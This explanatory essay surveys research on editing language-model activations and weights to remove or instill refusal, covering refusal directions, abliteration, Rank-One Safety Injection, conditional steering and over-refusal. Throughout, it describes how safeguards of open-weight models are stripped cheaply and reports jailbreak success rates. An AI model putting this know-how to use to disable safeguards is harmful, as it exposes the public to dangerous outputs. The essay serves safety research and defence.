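# The Asymmetry Between Removing and Instilling Behaviors Through Representation Editing

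## What removing and instilling a behavior mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers train most of the models that the public uses to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. Refusal depends on the model's weights, the same numbers that underlie everything else it has learned, so anyone with access to the weights can change it. One way to do so is representation editing, in which the editor picks a direction in the space of the model's internal states and weakens or strengthens whatever the model represents along it. The same mathematics can be used to remove or instill a behavior, but one may be harder than the other. This possible difference matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change, because the developer's safeguards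 have to survive editing by strangers.

### Activations, directions and edits

For every token it processes, a language model computes a vector, or list of numbers, at each of its layers. These vectors are its activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's activations as a residual stream, one running vector per token. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something and adds the result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Editing works because of this additive design, since later layers read a vector added from outside the model the same way they read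 one added by a layer.

The editor still has to find the behavior among those thousands of dimensions. To do this, most researchers rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction, and that an activation lies further along that direction the more strongly the concept is present. The textbook example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", and the difference serves as a direction for gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples rule out the strong version. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version claims so little that it is hard to refute and gives little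 guidance about any new concept or model. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, a place inside it, a definition of the feature and a test dataset. The hypothesis therefore does not guarantee a direction for refusal, and researchers have to establish one for each model.

To find a direction, researchers usually run the model on inputs that bring out a behavior and on inputs that do not, average the activations over each set, and subtract one mean from the other. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to harmful and harmless requests and obtained what they call the refusal direction, which controls whether the model refuses.

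Two operations on such a direction matter most. Activation addition, also known as steering, adds a fixed vector r to an activation x, with a coefficient α that sets the strength and the sign:

x′ = x + αr

Directional ablation deletes whatever component the activation has along the direction, where r̂ is r rescaled to length one:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In a two-dimensional example, the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is the first axis. Adding the direction with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and with α = −2 it gives (1, 4). Ablating the direction gives (0, 4), both for this activation and for (7, 4), so the two inputs no longer differ. Subtracting a vector exactly undoes adding it, but no fixed vector undoes an ablation, because ablation erases the value that distinguished the inputs.

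An edit to activations changes a model's behavior only while someone is applying it. Arditi and colleagues showed that ablation has an exact permanent equivalent, popularly called abliteration, which alters the weights so that no layer can write along the direction. Permanent edits can also strengthen a behavior. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small weight change that permanently steers a model toward refusal. A permanent edit is saved in the model file, so people who download the altered model get the altered behavior without having to understand how it was made.

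### Where refusal comes from, and what holding the weights allows

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. It usually learns to refuse later, in fine-tuning, when developers train it further on a much smaller body of material so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. Some developers give the model sample replies to imitate. Others use preference optimization, in which the model learns from judgments about which of two replies is better. Neither method is designed to erase what the model learned before, so a model that declines to explain something dangerous may well still be able to explain it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

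Users of a hosted model send text to the developer's servers and get text back. They can try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusal, and some developers also sell fine-tuning through an interface they supervise. But the developer can filter inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse, enforce its usage policy and replace the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reverted an update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote. Existing copies of that model would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

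Anyone with a model's weights can turn off the filters, remove the developer's standing instructions, edit activations or retrain the model, all without anyone watching. Tampering means changing weights or activations to weaken a model's safeguards. One common form is harmful fine-tuning, which trains the model further on harmful examples until the safeguard wears away.

### The symmetry claim

Since α can be positive or negative, the same method can strengthen or weaken a behavior. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, calls steering "inherently dual use", and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes it as "bidirectional behavioral control". Abu Shairah and colleagues based their method on this two-way control, amplifying the kind of direction that attackers remove.

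The claim is hard to dispute as a statement about which operations exist, but it does not establish how well each one works. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in both directions, and another model, which was not told the direction, graded their free-text answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, moved as the claim predicts, falling from 2.29 to 1.35 when steered down and rising to 2.77 when steered up. Steering against refusal lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.25, but contrary to the claim, steering toward it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. I would not rely heavily on this evidence.

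 Raj used only 24 prompts per behavior, chose the steering strengths on multiple-choice questions, and did not check the grader against human ratings.

The best tool may also depend on whether the goal is to remove or instill a behavior. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) compares adding or deleting a whole refusal direction with adjusting a few narrow features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, identifies in the activations. Deleting narrow features removed refusal more precisely than deleting the whole direction. But when refusal was injected into Google's Gemma-2-9B, amplifying the narrow features greatly reduced the model's capability, and adding the whole direction avoided that loss.

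### Three comparisons and a reversed case

People who ask whether removing refusal is cheaper than the alternative can have at least three alternatives in mind.

Instilling refusal can mean making a model refuse any request, even a harmless one. This is the direct opposite of removing refusal, and it requires no judgment about which requests deserve a refusal. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to one model's activations, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Comparing removal with this kind of refusal tests the geometry, but a developer learns little about safety from it because nobody would want to use the resulting model.

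Developers want selective refusal, where a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. Removing refusal doesn't require selectivity, because the model was already going to answer harmless requests. But an edit that installs refusal must leave harmless requests unaffected, which is a problem for a fixed vector because it pushes on every request alike. *AlphaSteer* (2025) treats improving safety while preserving utility (how well a model still does ordinary work) as the core issue in safety steering. Earlier methods either adjusted the direction to better target malicious prompts or applied the steering only under certain conditions. It is also easier to strengthen refusal in a model that already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones than to install it in a model that has had no safety training.

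Persistence is the survival of a behavior after someone edits or retrains the model to remove it. The developer trains and releases the model first, and the attacker acts afterwards, possibly as an adaptive attacker who knows the defense and adjusts to it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only make this more laborious. Persistence is therefore a matter of degree. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), abliteration easily neutralized refusal training used alone, while a mixture of filtered data, rephrased text, tags and refusals held up better. The counterpart of persistent refusal would be a removal that survives attempts to restore refusal. Attackers rarely need that, because nobody else can change their copy of the model.

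Sometimes the defender is the one trying to remove a harmful behavior, such as a backdoor, which is harmful behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The model is then less safe if the behavior persists. If removal is easy whatever the behavior, defenders should benefit here as much as attackers do elsewhere, but they may not if attackers' advantage comes from something else, such as moving last.

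### Costs and measures

Of the resources needed to change a model's behavior, compute is the easiest to report, but it is also easy to misread. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5. Papers on defenses more often count the training steps a defense withstands, but Casper and colleagues point out that running thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing units, which makes results hard to compare.

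Attackers also need data. Finding the refusal direction takes only example requests, whereas harmful fine-tuning also takes harmful answers to train on, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle collecting them is. The skill required is harder to measure, partly because others can reuse one skilled person's work. People have already released thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and a newcomer needs only to download one. Finally, a clumsy attack makes the model less useful to the attacker, just as a clumsy defense makes it less useful to every ordinary user.

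Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests a model complies with under attack. The rate depends on how compliance is judged. Some researchers count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and others use a classifier trained to recognize harmful compliance. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared such automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the refusal-phrase method overstated success by 0.48 on average. Many of the replies did not refuse but were useless to an attacker. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to reduce a model's capabilities along with its refusals.

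Their own measure, the StrongREJECT score, therefore rates willingness and usefulness together. A judge model records whether the reply is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A non-refusing reply rated 3 out of 5 for specificity and 5 out of 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. A model could average 0.4 over many requests by giving uniformly mediocre answers, so that average does not mean that 40% of attacks succeeded.

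Papers also use different versions of the score. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) replaces convincingness with correctness, which makes sense when testing whether a model has dangerous knowledge, because a fluent wrong answer can be convincing. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the original rubric to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, but scores only the final answer, so harmful material in the reasoning does not count.

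The most common measure of utility is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic and professional subjects. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with more answer options. A model can keep its MMLU score and still get worse at other tasks. Raj chose steering strengths that lowered scores on MMLU and two other exams by at most 3 percentage points, but the steered models still lost an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The size of that loss is uncertain because the sample had only 64 questions and only 14 of 56 conditions showed clear evidence of a drop.

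Exams like these can also miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because few exam questions resemble a harmful request. Researchers measure it separately as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Attack success rate means little without this measure, because attacks never succeed on a model that refuses everything. Persistence has no scale of its own, so researchers tamper with the model and then measure attack success or the StrongREJECT score again. Any figure for persistence therefore holds only for the kind and amount of tampering used.

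## The refusal direction: one vector that removes refusal or induces it

Most research on editing refusal builds on an experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who tested whether one direction could switch refusal both off and on. They used 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had taught refusal through sample replies and others through preference optimization, so a result that held for all 13 models was unlikely to be specific to one training method.

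### The vector and the two edits

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference of means r = μ − ν, where μ is the mean activation on harmful requests and ν is the mean on harmless ones. Directional ablation is x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is r rescaled to length one, and activation addition is x′ = x + r. The addition needs no strength α because the length of r is already the distance between the mean harmless and mean harmful activations. They added r at a single layer but ablated r̂ at every layer, because otherwise a later layer could write the deleted component back. Abliteration achieves the same effect as ablation permanently by editing the weights.

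A model with two numbers per activation can illustrate both edits. Suppose its activations average (3, 2) on harmful requests and (0.5, 2) on harmless ones, and it refuses whenever the first number exceeds 1.5. The second number represents everything else the model needs to answer, such as the topic. Then r = (2.5, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0).

| Request | Unedited | After ablation | After addition |
|---|---|---|---|
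| Harmful | (3, 2), refuses | (0, 2), complies | (5.5, 2), refuses |
| Harmless | (0.5, 2), complies | (0, 2), complies | (3, 2), refuses |

Ablation makes the model comply with both requests. It does not change the second number, so the model still has what it needs to answer. Addition makes the model refuse the harmless request too.

In real models, the vector r rarely lines up with one coordinate, and it includes anything else that differs on average between the two sets of requests. Researchers therefore have to measure whether ablation affects the rest of the model.

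### Both edits worked on all thirteen models

To test removal, Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. They scored every reply twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a classifier that detects unsafe content. The two scores can differ because a reply can be safe without being a refusal. For example, when asked for irrefutable proof that the Earth is flat, one edited model did not refuse but explained that the Earth is round.

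The unedited models refused nearly every request, and ablation cut refusals and produced unsafe replies across the set. For Meta's Llama-3 8B, ablation reduced the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1% and the share that the classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. At least 14% of the edited model's replies therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still judged safe.

To test the opposite effect, Arditi and colleagues added r while the models responded to 100 harmless everyday instructions. The models refused instructions they would normally answer. The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

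They also looked for the direction in four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned to refuse. Activations on harmful requests already lay further along it than activations on harmless ones. This suggests that safety training connects refusal to a distinction the model had already learned, rather than building the direction from nothing. If so, ablation only has to break that connection.

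The direction also seems to matter in unedited models. In the smallest of the 13 models, the researchers appended a nonsense string that works as a jailbreak to harmful requests. The string suppressed the refusal direction until the activations resembled those of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not have this effect. The test covered only one string on one model, so it is weak evidence about how jailbreaks work in general.

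### What removal costs

Before this experiment, people usually removed refusal from open-weight models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. Arditi and colleagues did this to Llama-3 8B for comparison, and training took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning removed slightly more refusal than ablation did, leaving no refusal phrases and only 8% of replies judged safe. But the researchers first had to assemble 243 harmful requests with harmful answers, which they obtained from another model and filtered, and they describe building such a dataset as non-trivial. Ablation needs no such answers and no gradient-based training, in which weights are adjusted step by step. At least for a model of this size, it therefore saves an attacker effort on data more than it saves computing time.

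The edited models kept most of their abilities. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K. The average loss across the 13 models was below 1% on every test but one. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K and from 56.8 to 54.8 on MMLU.

Ablation consistently lowered scores on only one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All 13 models scored worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of the questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes or misinformation, where a truthful answer involves rejecting the premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama-3 8B rejected the claim, while the edited version offered reasons for a cover-up. Ablation apparently weakened the related tendency to reject false premises along with refusal itself.

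An attacker could instead subtract r. On Llama-3 8B this removed refusal about as well as ablation did, but it disturbed the model more. Arditi and colleagues measured each model's error in predicting the original model's replies to harmless instructions. The error was 0.195 for the original, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction. The two-number model offers a possible explanation. Subtraction moves the harmful request from (3, 2) to (0.5, 2), where harmless requests normally lie, but it also moves the harmless request to (−2, 2), where requests rarely lie. Ablation moves both to (0, 2), close to the harmless average. So although subtracting r is the exact reverse of the addition that induces refusal, ablation is the better option for an attacker.

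### The uneven success rates

Arditi and colleagues also tested the permanently edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A classifier labeled each reply as compliant or not. The results depended heavily on whether the model received its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message.

| Edited model | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without it |
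|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's system prompt instructs the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only instructs it to be helpful. This difference doesn't fully explain the models' different results. Giving Llama-2's prompt to two edited Qwen models lowered attack success only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% for the smaller model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the larger. Across 12 different system prompts, attack success averaged 76.7% on Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and 30.0% on Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general, but the experiment did not establish why.

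The right-hand column, without the system prompt, matters more for judging risk because anyone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out. The left-hand column matters for the theory. With the system prompt in place, Llama-2 70B complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests even after the direction was ablated, which should not happen if refusal strictly required that direction. Either the model has another way to decline, or the edit did not capture everything that carries refusal. A jailbreak that optimizes a separate prompt for each request succeeded 36.0% of the time on the unedited model with the same system prompt, so ablation was not the most effective attack in that setting.

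### Where "no refusal" lies

Arditi and colleagues presented their method as proof that such a direction exists, and said that their way of extracting it was probably not the best. One possible flaw is that ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that zero may not mean the absence of refusal. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here is the component's normal value on harmless requests.

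The two-number model worked because its harmless average, 0.5, happened to be close to zero. Suppose instead that harmless requests average (10, 2), harmful ones (12.5, 2), and refusal begins at 11. The vector r is still (2.5, 0), but ablation now sends every request to (0, 2), far from anything the model normally computes. Marshall and colleagues therefore put back the harmless average along the direction and then add as much of r as they want:

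x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + r̂(r̂ᵀν) + αr

The same formula maps every request to (10, 2) when α = 0, and the model complies. When α = 1, it maps every request to (12.5, 2), and the model refuses. In both cases, the result does not depend on the original value of x along the direction.

Marshall and colleagues tried this on ten models. On Llama 3 8B, whether the model refused depended almost entirely on α, whereas with plain addition the request still made a difference. Plain ablation made one recurrent model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back over all of it as a transformer does, produce nonsense, but the corrected edit left it coherent. Recurrent models are uncommon, and plain ablation had left Arditi and colleagues' 13 transformers coherent, so the correction may matter little for most of the models people download. The corrected edit also still uses a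 single direction and changes only the point from which to measure along it.

### One direction or several

If refusal depends on a single direction, an attacker needs to find only that one, and a defender can try to train the model to refuse without it. If refusal depends on several independent mechanisms, removing one should leave the others working.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more than one refusal direction. They searched for directions by optimization rather than by subtracting averages. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behavior on harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions, each consisting of all the nonnegative combinations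 of up to five mutually perpendicular vectors. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions inside the cone had little effect.

Perpendicular directions need not correspond to separate mechanisms. In the original two-number model, which refuses when the first number exceeds 1.5, take a harmful request at (3, 0). Ablating the upward diagonal, (1, 1), moves it to (1.5, −1.5), and ablating the perpendicular downward diagonal, (1, −1), moves it to (1.5, 1.5). Both edits end the refusal because both lower the first number to 1.5, and refusal depends only on that number. In real networks, perpendicular directions can also interact because later layers transform what earlier layers write. Wollschläger and colleagues chose a direction perpendicular to the difference of means and found that ablating either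 one weakened the model's expression of the other in later layers.

They therefore set a stricter test, under which two directions count as independent only if ablating one leaves the other's expression unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, though each new one removed less refusal than those before it. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, ablating independent directions together removed more refusal with each one added, and ablating four removed more than ablating the difference of means. These results are better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are. However, the researchers used the same target replies to find every direction, and they had produced those replies by editing along the original difference of means. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

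These findings matter less for an attacker than for the theory. Wollschläger and colleagues compared a single optimized direction with the simple difference of means and found that ablating either one removed refusal about equally well. The optimized direction did less collateral damage, with a drop in TruthfulQA performance about 40% smaller on average. Part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues measured therefore came from a rough estimate of the direction.

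### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse requests that are not dangerous, for instance when a question is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the Gemma model, the typical similarity was between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Refusals on safety grounds formed one cluster, and refusals over missing information or ability formed another.

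When the researchers added these directions to the models' activations, the differences nearly disappeared. They tested each model on 200 requests, chosen so that the unedited model was right exactly half the time, answering some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions usually pushed refusal of harmful requests above 90%, but it also raised refusal of harmless requests. Overall accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% in every case, so the steered models were no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording, with some directions making a model talk about being an AI without a body and others about legality or harm.

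The effects of ablation varied more by category. On a pooled set of harmful requests that the models normally refuse, ablating a direction from a single category reversed between 0% and 73.5% of refusals, usually under 25%. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma 2. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that the categories share a common core. They found further support using sparse autoencoders, identifying a small set of features active across many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few.

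The direction from core safety refusals reversed only 14.1% of the pooled refusals in Llama 3 8B, even though Arditi and colleagues had nearly eliminated refusal in the same model. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, while 30% to 50% of the other refusals remained. These results are hard to reconcile unless the pool contains many refusals of other kinds, or the direction varies with the requests used to define it.

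Two recent papers also distinguish safety refusals from other refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds separate directions for refusing because the model does not know the answer and refusing because the request is harmful. Adding either direction generally increased refusal, though the size of the increase varied widely between model families, and shifted the model's stated reason toward the one associated with that direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction is enough to suppress refusals from safety training, but that even a five-dimensional set of directions does not reliably control refusal in general. The single-direction account therefore best fits safety refusals, the type an attacker most wants to remove.

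Even for safety refusals, the "refusal direction" may not represent refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that it might represent harm or danger instead of the decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports this distinction with a task in which steering along a harmfulness direction and steering along a refusal direction had opposite effects. A model could therefore still recognize a request as harmful after losing its tendency to refuse it.

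### Reasoning models, larger models and newer releases

The models in the original experiment had to choose between refusing and complying by the time they began their reply. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first and can make that choice while writing it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this on four open-weight models with 1,946 requests, sampling up to five chains of thought for each request and up to five final answers for each chain. Answers to the same request varied much less when they followed the same chain of thought, so the decision was not complete before the reasoning began. In one model, the first sentence could determine the outcome, and two openings with almost the same meaning reliably led to opposite results. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually.

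Ablation still increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in models that do not reason. It also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value, whereas Arditi and colleagues had seen average losses below 1%. The comparison is loose, because the benchmarks differ and a small disturbance may accumulate over a long chain of thought but not show up on a multiple-choice exam. Still, an attacker who ablates a single direction in a reasoning model loses some of its capability, which was hardly true of the older chat models.

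Size alone does not protect a model from having its refusal removed. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) lowered refusal in a 320-billion-parameter model by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven benchmarks and detected no change in capability, although some refusal remained. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that removal had not become uniformly harder with time, since the result depended on the pair and the method.

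## Using the same edits to add safety

Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so researchers who want selective refusal have tried adding only a small amount of it, or adding it only when a request looks harmful.

### A small permanent push toward refusal

Abu Shairah and colleagues call their weight change Rank-One Safety Injection. They compute a safety direction ŝ, of length one, as a difference of means over 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They then change every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

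W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. The added matrix has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of ŝ. Abliteration, W′ = W − ŝ(ŝᵀW), is also a rank-one change, but it subtracts exactly the component of W's output along ŝ. For an input z, the injection instead adds α(w̄ᵀz)ŝ, where w̄ᵀz is the average of the entries of Wz. The amount added therefore varies from token to token, but nothing in the formula ties it to how harmful the request is. Any selectivity has to come from the model, which is already closer to refusing harmful requests than harmless ones.

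The researchers tested nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 550 harmful requests and counted the replies that a safety classifier judged safe. They also counted how many of 512 everyday instructions each model still followed. Before editing, six models already gave safe replies to more than 95% of the harmful requests, so they had little room to improve. The other three improved more, but they also had larger drops in the number of everyday instructions they followed.

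| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% |

The benefit was clearer on jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate fell from 90.7% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 14.8% to 1.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest Qwen model still complied with 58.8% of these prompts, down from 91.8%.

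MMLU scores changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 points. TruthfulQA scores rose for all nine models, by 0.7 to 2.9 points, whereas ablation had lowered them in Arditi and colleagues' models. This is a further sign that refusing a request and rejecting a false premise are related.

Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that even the smallest models gained more safe replies than they lost answers to harmless requests. That comparison weights harmful and harmless requests equally, but most users send harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the edit would, at the rates for Qwen2.5 0.5B, produce about 9 more safe replies to harmful requests and block about 713 more harmless requests. Everyday instructions, like exam questions, are also an easy test of over-refusal.

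The researchers also edited four Dolphin models, whose makers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. These models refused so little that comparing harmful with harmless requests would not have isolated a refusal direction. So the researchers gave each model a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests, computed the direction, and removed the prompt for testing. Safe replies rose from 65.8% to 100% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 23.5% to 46.0% for the smallest, with almost no loss on harmless requests. When they computed the direction without the system prompt, three of the four models became less safe after the edit.

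The edit worked less well against jailbreaks than on plain requests, where it had a perfect score. "Do anything now" prompts, a well-known family of jailbreaks, succeeded 90.3% of the time on the same 8-billion-parameter model before the edit and 82.3% after it.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusal, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tests a similar injection as a repair. The model was a Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on medical data. Injecting the refusal direction from the model before that fine-tuning cut the success of an optimized jailbreak from 31 to 4, but a different attack measure rose slightly, from 1.4 to 2.8. So the old direction still worked after the weights had changed, although it did not help against every attack.

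### Adding refusal only when a request looks harmful

A fixed push cannot tell requests apart, so Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a test in front of it. They use a refusal vector v and a second vector c, the condition vector, which separates harmful from harmless requests. With h as the activation, the edit is

h′ = h + f(h) · αv

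where f(h) is 1 if the test fires and 0 otherwise. The test measures the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, and compares the result with a threshold θ. That similarity works out to |h · c| / (|h||c|), or how closely the activation lines up with c regardless of sign. In practice the researchers also apply a nonlinear function to the projection, and the test fires above or below the threshold depending on where in the model they apply it. They let a search choose the threshold that best separated the training examples.

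To compute c, they generated 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories and paired them with harmless ones. They then measured refusal on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests they had not used before.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

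For comparison, Llama-2 13B, which Meta had trained for safety in the usual way, refused 88.4% of the harmful requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Adding v without the test raised refusal of both kinds of request in all seven edited models. Nearly all the selectivity therefore came from the test, which took little compute. Lee and colleagues say that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

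The results for Hermes 2 Pro suggest that selectivity comes from distinctions the model has already learned. The model answered most harmful requests, yet its activations separated them from harmless ones well enough for the test to work. Lee and colleagues also found that adding more examples soon stopped helping, which they attribute to the method's reliance on these existing distinctions. A model that had never learned to recognize harm would presumably gain much less.

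Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse exactly the requests the method would otherwise not affect. This is useful for building a health assistant that declines every other topic, for example. Subtracting v when the test is positive removes refusal for a chosen category just as easily, though attackers rarely need such precision.

Conditional steering also doesn't persist in an open-weight model, because people who download the model can run it without the extra step. A developer can't fold the step into the existing weight matrices, because a yes-or-no test is not a linear operation. *AlphaSteer* replaces the yes-or-no test with a null-space constraint. The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it maps to zero. The constraint is meant to place harmless activations there, so that steering barely changes them.

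### Reducing over-refusal without losing safety

Selectivity is also difficult when the developer wants less refusal. Models sometimes decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five steering methods to reduce this over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They checked whether the models still refused harmful requests, with and without jailbreak text in front.

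Their figures for difference-of-means steering follow. The safety scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that a classifier found no harmful content.

| Model | Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
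| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

All four models became clearly less safe under jailbreaks, even though the researchers had tried to prevent this by including refusals of harmful requests among the examples of behavior to keep. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have thought most of these edits were safe.

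One of the five methods protects refusal more directly. It computes separate directions for false refusal and true refusal, removes the part of the first that lies along the second, and ablates what remains. Safety scores under jailbreaks still fell by 0.25 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.09 to 0.12 for the other models.

Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the activations. Jailbreak text moved the activations of harmful requests toward the region of harmless ones, and a vector that raises compliance in that region also raises it for disguised requests. Conditional steering may have the same weakness, because its test also relies on harmful and harmless activations being far apart.

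### Why ablation cancels what was added

None of these experiments settles what happens when an attacker edits the weights afterwards. For the refusal direction itself, a few lines of algebra do. Directional ablation multiplies an activation by (I − r̂r̂ᵀ), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Because r̂ has length one, r̂ᵀr̂ = 1, and ablating r̂ itself gives

(I − r̂r̂ᵀ)r̂ = r̂ − r̂(r̂ᵀr̂) = r̂ − r̂ = 0

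Suppose a developer adds any amount β of the direction to an activation x, and an attacker then ablates it:

(I − r̂r̂ᵀ)(x + βr̂) = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)x

The right-hand side does not contain β. A developer can make the push ten times stronger and the attacker ends up with the same activation. The same holds for weights edited by Rank-One Safety Injection:

(I − ŝŝᵀ)(W + αŝw̄ᵀ) = (I − ŝŝᵀ)W

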